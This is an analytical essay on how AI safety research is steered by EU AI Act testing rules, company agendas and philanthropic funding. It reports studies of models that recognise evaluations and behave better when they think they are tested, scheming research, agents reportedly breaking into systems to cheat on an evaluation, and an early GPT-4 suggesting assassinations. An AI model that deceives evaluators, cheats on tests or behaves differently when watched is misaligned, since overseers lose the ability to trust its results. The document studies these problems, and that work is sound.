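The step on propensities has no accepted test, because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so outside it. A company can rely on capability tests as long as its model cannot escape or disable its monitors. Once the model can, the company has to show that it won't, or that other safeguards would stop it. The drafters recognised part of this problem. They list a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" as a possible source of risk and tell companies to minimise deception during tests, but they had no accepted test of propensities to prescribe.

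### What a passed test fails to establish

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from an evaluation or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks, the kind most relevant to loss of control. But the researchers asked the models directly, so the result does not show that a model would consider whether it was being tested without being prompted, or act on that judgement.

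Other experiments suggest that some models recognise tests and behave better in them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an automated auditor in September 2025, the model remarked in about 13 percent of the transcripts that it might be in a test. Researchers then suppressed the internal activity they had linked to recognising tests, and in some of these experiments the model misbehaved more often. In the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI that reduced scheming to under 1 percent, models acted covertly less often when researchers edited their written reasoning to say that the situation was a test, and more often when they edited it to say that the situation was real.

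Tim Hua and colleagues tried to turn this kind of intervention into a better test. They trained a model to add a particular type of note to its code only when it thought it was being evaluated. By adjusting its internal activity, they could get it to write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt made clear that this was a test. They could check the result because they had trained the behavior themselves. A company testing a commercial model does not know in advance how the model will behave in real use, so it cannot easily tell whether the adjustment has worked.

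By early 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had become a practical obstacle to assessing them. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no extreme misbehaviour, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Apollo judged that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, and that these would take a long time to develop. The Code's 20 working days may be enough to run an existing test, but probably not to develop a new one for a model that recognises existing tests.

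Running more tests does not necessarily help. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that a model would misbehave in real use, and let *q* be the chance that such a model would pass every test anyway. If a well-behaved model always passes, then the chance that a model that has passed would still misbehave is

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Suppose *p* is 10 percent and a badly behaved model fails any test it doesn't recognise. If it has an independent 80 percent chance of recognising each of 20 tests, *q* is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, and passing them all reduces the danger from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. But all 20 tests may share a feature that reveals they are tests, such as implausibly convenient opportunities to misbehave. If there is an 80 percent chance that the model recognises that feature, and therefore every test, the danger falls only to 8 percent, and another thousand tests of the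 same kind would not reduce it further. The drafters recommend large samples, which help when the chances are independent but not when the tests share such a feature. They also recommend varied tests, which help only if the variation removes what the model recognises.

Models can undermine a test by cheating as well as by pretending to behave. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation. Even a failed attempt would have made the score unreliable.

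### Evaluations the AI Office is buying

The AI Office can test models itself as well as read companies' reports. To prepare, it put out a €9.08 million tender, described in The EU AI Act Newsletter. Four of the six lots cover the Code's named risks, one covers "sociotechnical" risks, and one is for software to test AI agents. On each of the five risk lots, contractors build evaluation tools, monitor new developments, and hold workshops with the AI Office to write scenarios and set thresholds.

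FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In February 2026 it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it would work for three years with SaferAI and with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on manipulation, where it will try to get models to misbehave. Most of the three years' work was still to come in December 2026, and the results that matter most for alignment would have to come from the separate lot on loss of control.

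The budget is small. If the AI Office divided it equally among the lots and spent it over three years, each lot would get about €500,000 a year, enough for a handful of specialists. The whole purchase would cost roughly an eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. But it could have more influence than its size suggests, because contractors will help the AI Office set thresholds. Companies currently define the tiers that decide whether their own models are acceptable, and a regulator with its own thresholds would be much better placed to challenge them.

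According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the new tools are to be private to the Commission. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for companies to train models on them, but also prevents other researchers from finding faults in the tests. DARPA's speech tests were secret before each round, and the results were published afterwards. The AI Office could do the same for tests that would not help anyone build a weapon, which probably include many of those on loss of control.

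The small pool of experts also creates conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped organise a letter urging the Commission to use its powers with confidence, and it earns money from the Commission's testing. That does not make its advice wrong, but Weinberg's complaint about expert panels applies to it.

### The case that the law improves research

Companies already had reasons to test their models before the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks for dangerous capabilities by mid-2024. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's measures with what the industry was doing. The Act therefore makes the most difference where a company would otherwise have stopped testing or never started.

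Manipulation is the clearest example. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities tracked under its framework, preferring to handle it through other policies. Three months later the Code made manipulation one of the four risks every signatory must assess. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. It had already studied the subject before the Code, but the timing fits the claim that a legal duty can keep companies working on a question when their own interest in it varies.

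The Code also requires companies to use methods that are at least "state of the art", which its drafters define as going beyond best practice. An academic who develops a better test can therefore change what several of the world's largest companies have to do. Few other alignment researchers have such a direct way to get their work used. The requirement should also attract funders, because it is easier to justify funding a test that companies must use than one they can ignore.

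Outside researchers may gain even more from the Code's rules on access. After release, a company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and, where these exist, to the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it can usually delay publication by no more than 30 working days. University researchers have often lacked such access, which lets them pursue questions that neither the company nor the Commission thought to ask. However, the company still writes the criteria for selecting evaluators.

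### The case that it favours tests companies can finish

A company needs an answer before it can release a model, so it has reason to favour a test that takes a few weeks over research into why models become deceptive, which could take years and might fail. Holmström and Milgrom's model of two tasks also applies here, because a company has more to put in its report if it spends its safety budget on 40 solid capability tests than if it spends it on a partial theory of deception.

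The acceptance rules strengthen this pull. For the four named risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, and may also include propensities. This is reasonable for biological weapons, where the main concern is what a model knows. For loss of control, the central question for alignment is what a capable model will choose to do, but companies must base the decision on capabilities, which researchers can already measure fairly well. Companies must still test propensities, but a poor test need not affect the model's tier.

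Current practice suggests that companies find some parts of the testing rules easier to meet than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' testing with the Code's rule on drawing out a model's full abilities. It recorded practices such as giving a model more computing time, or several attempts, in tests of cyberattacks and weapons. These help if the testers have not tried hard enough, but much less if the model is holding back on purpose.

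The demand for state-of-the-art methods can also discourage companies from developing stricter tests. A company that invents one creates a new obligation for itself and its competitors. If its own model might fail, it has a reason to keep the test private or not to look for one. The drafters wanted companies to advance the science of safety, but they put this in the Code's recitals, which explain its aims, rather than among its commitments. The Code lists mathematical guarantees and ways of making a model's reasoning transparent only as examples of possible safeguards.

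The AI Office could counteract some of this by challenging weak evidence, if it has enough staff. Soares reports that it employs 145 people, 38 of them on its AI safety team. The Code's drafters called for 100 on that team in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. A small team with hundreds of reports to read would have good reason to prefer standard scores to unusual arguments.

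The drafters also worried that staff had so many urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to study where AI was heading. The Commission has since proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. It has also recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Abate specialises in formal verification and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so the office has at least one adviser with a long-standing interest in kinds of evidence other than testing.

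### Looking for a shift in research

Nobody appears to have published data on whether researchers changed topics after the Code came out in July 2025. Counting papers on dangerous capabilities would not be enough to tell, because models became much more capable over the same period and would have attracted more testing anyway. Someone could instead check whether papers on manipulation, which the Code names as a risk, increased more after July 2025 than papers on a similar risk it does not name, and whether the difference is larger at companies that signed the Code. They could also compare the growth in papers that test propensities with the growth in papers that test capabilities. If the critics are right, capability tests should have grown faster, particularly in the months before companies had to report.

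The drafters asked for a review of the chapter about every two years, which would mean a revision around mid-2027. The revised chapter could require companies to report how often a model mentioned being tested and whether it behaved differently when it did. This would take little work, because companies can search transcripts they already have. It is harder to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, and a duty to report such cases would create demand for the interpretability research that the current Code leaves optional.

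## Companies and philanthropies: who chooses when governments do not

European law gives companies a reason to test their models, but managers still choose most of the alignment research their staff do. Outside the companies, one American foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Researchers who take no government money therefore work mostly on questions that a company or a foundation wants answered. Anyone who says governments steer research badly has to compare them with companies and foundations, which also steer it.

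### Problems that companies want solved

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is a 2025 list of problems that the company would like outsiders to study. Members of its alignment team wrote up the problems they thought important and sorted them into categories without ranking them. They wanted research that people could do now and that would help AI developers make future systems safe. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that Anthropic has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them.

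Anthropic offered no money for this work, but a list like this can still influence what outsiders study. Someone who hopes to work at the company, or to have their results used there, has good reason to start from the list.

Several of the problems come from products already on sale. Anthropic wants better tests of jailbreaks, tricks that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. It asks how a chatbot's personality affects its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and when people can believe the reasoning a model writes out before answering. It also wants monitors of a model's internal activity that are reliable enough for commercial systems.

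Other problems are longer-term, especially how to train a system on tasks that people can't judge well. Anthropic compares such a system to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to give answers that earn high marks even when they are wrong. Suppose the graders misjudge one question in ten. If their mistakes are random, a model can do no better than answer correctly and score 90 percent. If the graders always fall for the same misconceptions, a model can raise its score from 90 to 100 percent by giving the wrong answers they believe, so training would reward it for learning what people get wrong.

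Google DeepMind's agenda, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025, covers similar ground. They focus on misuse and misalignment, and assume that developers will keep building AI in roughly the current way. They prefer safeguards that fit into existing training methods, so that the company could apply them quickly if dangerous abilities arrived early. This preference is sensible for a company that may need a safeguard next year, but it disadvantages approaches that need a different kind of system, such as ARIA's gatekeepers or the predictor without goals that Bengio's LawZero is building.

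Sarewitz and Pielke would approve of much in both agendas, because they were written by people who work beside those who would use the results. But both agendas assume that the company will keep building more capable models, so they are unlikely to lead anyone to study whether it should.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pooled money with several philanthropies in late 2023 to set up the AI Safety Fund, which had a little over $10 million. It called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, which the fund chose from more than 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, about half of the projects concern biological or computer attacks, and many would produce a benchmark or an evaluation. Apollo Research's project on monitors for scheming agents comes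 closest to alignment. The forum, an industry body that now runs the fund, will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects. Critics expect governments to favour measurable, near-term questions, but this fund favoured them without government direction.

### Alignment research that backfires

If companies already pay for some alignment research, a government or foundation has to decide what to add. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, start from the fact that alignment research makes AI more useful as well as safer, since a chatbot that does what its developer intends is a better product. Companies will pay for that benefit themselves, so publicly minded funders should look for work that reduces accidents or misuse the most relative to how much it increases usefulness.

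The reasoning is that funding a project achieves less if a company would probably do the work anyway. Suppose one project would reduce risk by ten units, but there is a 90 percent chance that a company would do it without the funding. Another would reduce risk by only four units, but that chance is 10 percent. On average, funding the larger project reduces risk by one extra unit, and funding the smaller one reduces it by an extra 3.6.

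Guest and colleagues then describe four ways in which alignment research can increase danger:

- It can speed up AI's capabilities more than it improves safeguards, for instance by making current models better at helping to build the next ones.
- It can reassure people too much, so that they neglect other precautions.
- It can make a system safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for everyone else.
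- It can make a system obey someone who wants to do harm.

They illustrate the danger of obedience with an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version.

The problem of systems that are only safe enough for their developers, which they call the "dangerous valley", is the least obvious. Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer 10 units and benefit everyone else by another 10, while an accident would cost the developer 50 and everyone else 1,000. The developer gains from a release if the chance of an accident is below 10/50, or 20 percent. Society as a whole gains only if it is below 20/1,050, or about 2 percent. Research that cuts the chance from 30 percent to 10 percent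 makes the system three times safer, and so persuades the developer to release it, at an expected cost to society of

(0.10 × 1,050) − 20 = 85 units.

If researchers got the chance down to 1 percent, society would gain 9.5 units. Society loses when they reduce the chance only partway and nobody can prevent the release. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a release that is too risky for the public. A foundation can't issue licences, so governments have a reason to be involved even if they choose research questions no better than anyone else. The paper concludes that funders can manage all four dangers well enough for alignment research to be very worthwhile.

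The advice is hard to follow because nobody can reliably predict how much a project will reduce risk and how much it will improve products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of alignment research and helped make chatbots good enough to sell. The Alignment Project's grant for work on optimisers at Stanford could turn out the same way. Guest and colleagues recommend asking outside experts to look for such side effects before funding a project, but this helps only if the experts can judge research before it is done.

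### A billion dollars from one foundation

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, invited proposals for technical AI safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million within five months, and more if it received enough good applications. It listed 21 areas in five groups and starred the ones it most wanted to fund. Most of the areas involved experiments on language models, such as attacking their safeguards, provoking them to fake good behaviour during training, or working out what happens inside them. Smaller groups covered theory and new ideas for aligning superhuman systems. The foundation chose the budget and the problems, and often suggested methods.

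Its spending has since grown quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Much of this money goes to work other than alignment research, which by Transformer's count got only around $12 million in 2024. Still, in August 2026 alone the foundation committed $352 million, about four times the UK institute's annual budget.

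A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The foundation says it works this way because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years and because its own staff time is the main limit on what it can do. Its grantmakers have about as much discretion as DARPA's programme managers, but they don't answer to a legislature.

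Its largest AI safety grant went to people who had recently chosen research questions for the British government. Geoffrey Irving left his post as the UK institute's chief scientist to found Resolution, a non-profit, with members of the institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how models learn. Resolution began in June 2026 and announced the $160 million grant in July (Pirate Wires, 2026). Resolution says the process took six weeks. Of the grant, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The full $160 million is more than four times what the Alignment Project had to share among 60 projects.

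Resolution argues that AI companies' methods are mostly reactive, in that they work but nobody can say when they will stop. It wants principled reasons to expect a system that behaves well in training to also behave well in situations that people can't control. One such reason would be a proof that, given enough training and data, a method reduces unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Irving and his colleagues don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then move real training closer to those assumptions. They plan to have AI do much of the work, because proofs give them a better way to discard false progress than experiments alone.

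They had two reasons for not joining an AI company. If they find only obstacles to alignment, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also believe that safety research at the companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", and that people who join with other ideas get pulled into urgent work on current models. Resolution competes with the companies for talent and money, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but the two company agendas give the criticism some support.

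The research areas on Resolution's list include debate, learning theory and game theory, all of which the UK team had promoted in government. Irving had worked on debate before he joined the institute. The state therefore contributed more by funding a few years of work on these questions than by choosing them, and a foundation will now fund much more. The departures may be one reason the institute ran no second round of the Alignment Project in 2026.

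For now, Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder. It also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A field that relies so much on one foundation is exposed to that foundation's mistakes. If each funder had an 80 percent chance of rejecting a good but unusual proposal, five funders judging independently would all reject it only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The benefit shrinks if the five consult the same few experts.

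Resolution plans to seek money from several sources, and it will pass on a small part of the grant to other researchers. It expects new philanthropy from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. That would add funders, but their wealth would depend on the success of AI companies, so they might be less willing to fund research that could prove alignment is harder than the companies think.

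### A list that researchers wrote together

Researchers have also tried to set priorities jointly. In April 2025, Singapore's government hosted a conference of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including China and the United States. They came from universities, safety institutes and rival AI companies. The organisers, who included Bengio, drafted a list of research priorities that drew on the first International AI Safety Report, then revised it using the participants' comments. They published it that May as the Singapore Consensus.

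The list has three unranked parts, on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. It also identifies areas where rivals would gain from working together, such as ways to check that a developer is keeping its promises, much as competing airlines benefit from sharing what they know about crashes. These areas are probably the most useful part of the list for a government nervous about cooperating with China.

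A funder who can afford only a tenth of the list gets little help from it. A ranking would have been more useful to funders, but fewer people might have agreed to it, because competing researchers can more easily agree to a document that has room for everyone's subject. Weinberg would have recognised the difficulty, since the participants were also the people who would receive the money.

### How often experts agree

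Open competitions, Guest and colleagues' outside reviewers and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers all rely on people who can tell good alignment research from bad before it is done. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether such people agree with one another. They had an AI model write 135 new proposals for research questions based on real proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

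At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement rose to 68 percent only where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, in fewer than one in five comparisons. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs of proposals at 77 percent.

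The 77 percent therefore describes the easy cases. Baig and colleagues also recorded why people disagreed. In 17 percent of cases someone had misread the proposal, which a careful panel can fix. More careful reading won't resolve the 23 percent in which researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, or the 21 percent in which they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently.

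Ten researchers are a small sample, and proposals from a single AI model may be more alike than real applications. But the results suggest that when a fund chooses 60 projects from 800, many of the choices near the cut-off depend on who sits on the panel. A funder could ask assessors how confident they are and give more weight to confident scores after discussion. Where nobody is confident, it could draw lots, as some science funders already do with proposals their panels can't separate. Even agreement among assessors wouldn't show that they had chosen well, because they can all be wrong.

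AI models did worse on the same test. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues found that nearly all the others scored close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks and measured how much computing each needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost, though the uncertainty is wide. Similarly, in political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to choose better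 questions.

### Cheap progress on measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how far AI agents can get in alignment research when people have already defined the problem. The agents worked on ten known failures of small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, each with three to five benchmarks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing a training method, trying it for about half an hour on one chip and sharing the results. Another AI model checked their code for cheating.

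For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60 percent of the gap. To combine *n* benchmarks, the researchers multiplied the shares and took the *n*th root. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, but one that closes 40 percent on all three scores 40 percent. This is a neat defence against the problem Holmström and Milgrom described, because an agent can't neglect one measured task to do better on another, but it doesn't protect anything that nobody measures.

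The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reported that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the methods of six experienced researchers. The agents' best methods also beat the best human ideas on all seven failures for which 28 researchers had submitted proposals. This comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

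Choosing the best of 150 attempts also exaggerates success. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmarks to guard against this. They also found that improving a model on a single benchmark did not generalise, so success depended heavily on the people who had chosen a varied set. The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Their scores for this fell in all ten cases, though each drop was within the margin of error.

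Chen and colleagues say that some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. The agents then have no score to improve. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends giving the agents every task that has a score, so that people can concentrate on which scores matter and what could go wrong. This division of labour fits the evidence, although TASTE gives little reason to think people are good at their part.

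Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips used to train the models. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or about $300,000 for a full working year, which would pay for about 310 such runs. A funder who gives a grant to reduce a known failure on an existing benchmark is now paying for work that agents can do for very little. The researcher's year would be better spent building a benchmark for a failure that has none, checking whether a falling score reflects a real change in behaviour, or working on a problem that nobody yet knows how to score.
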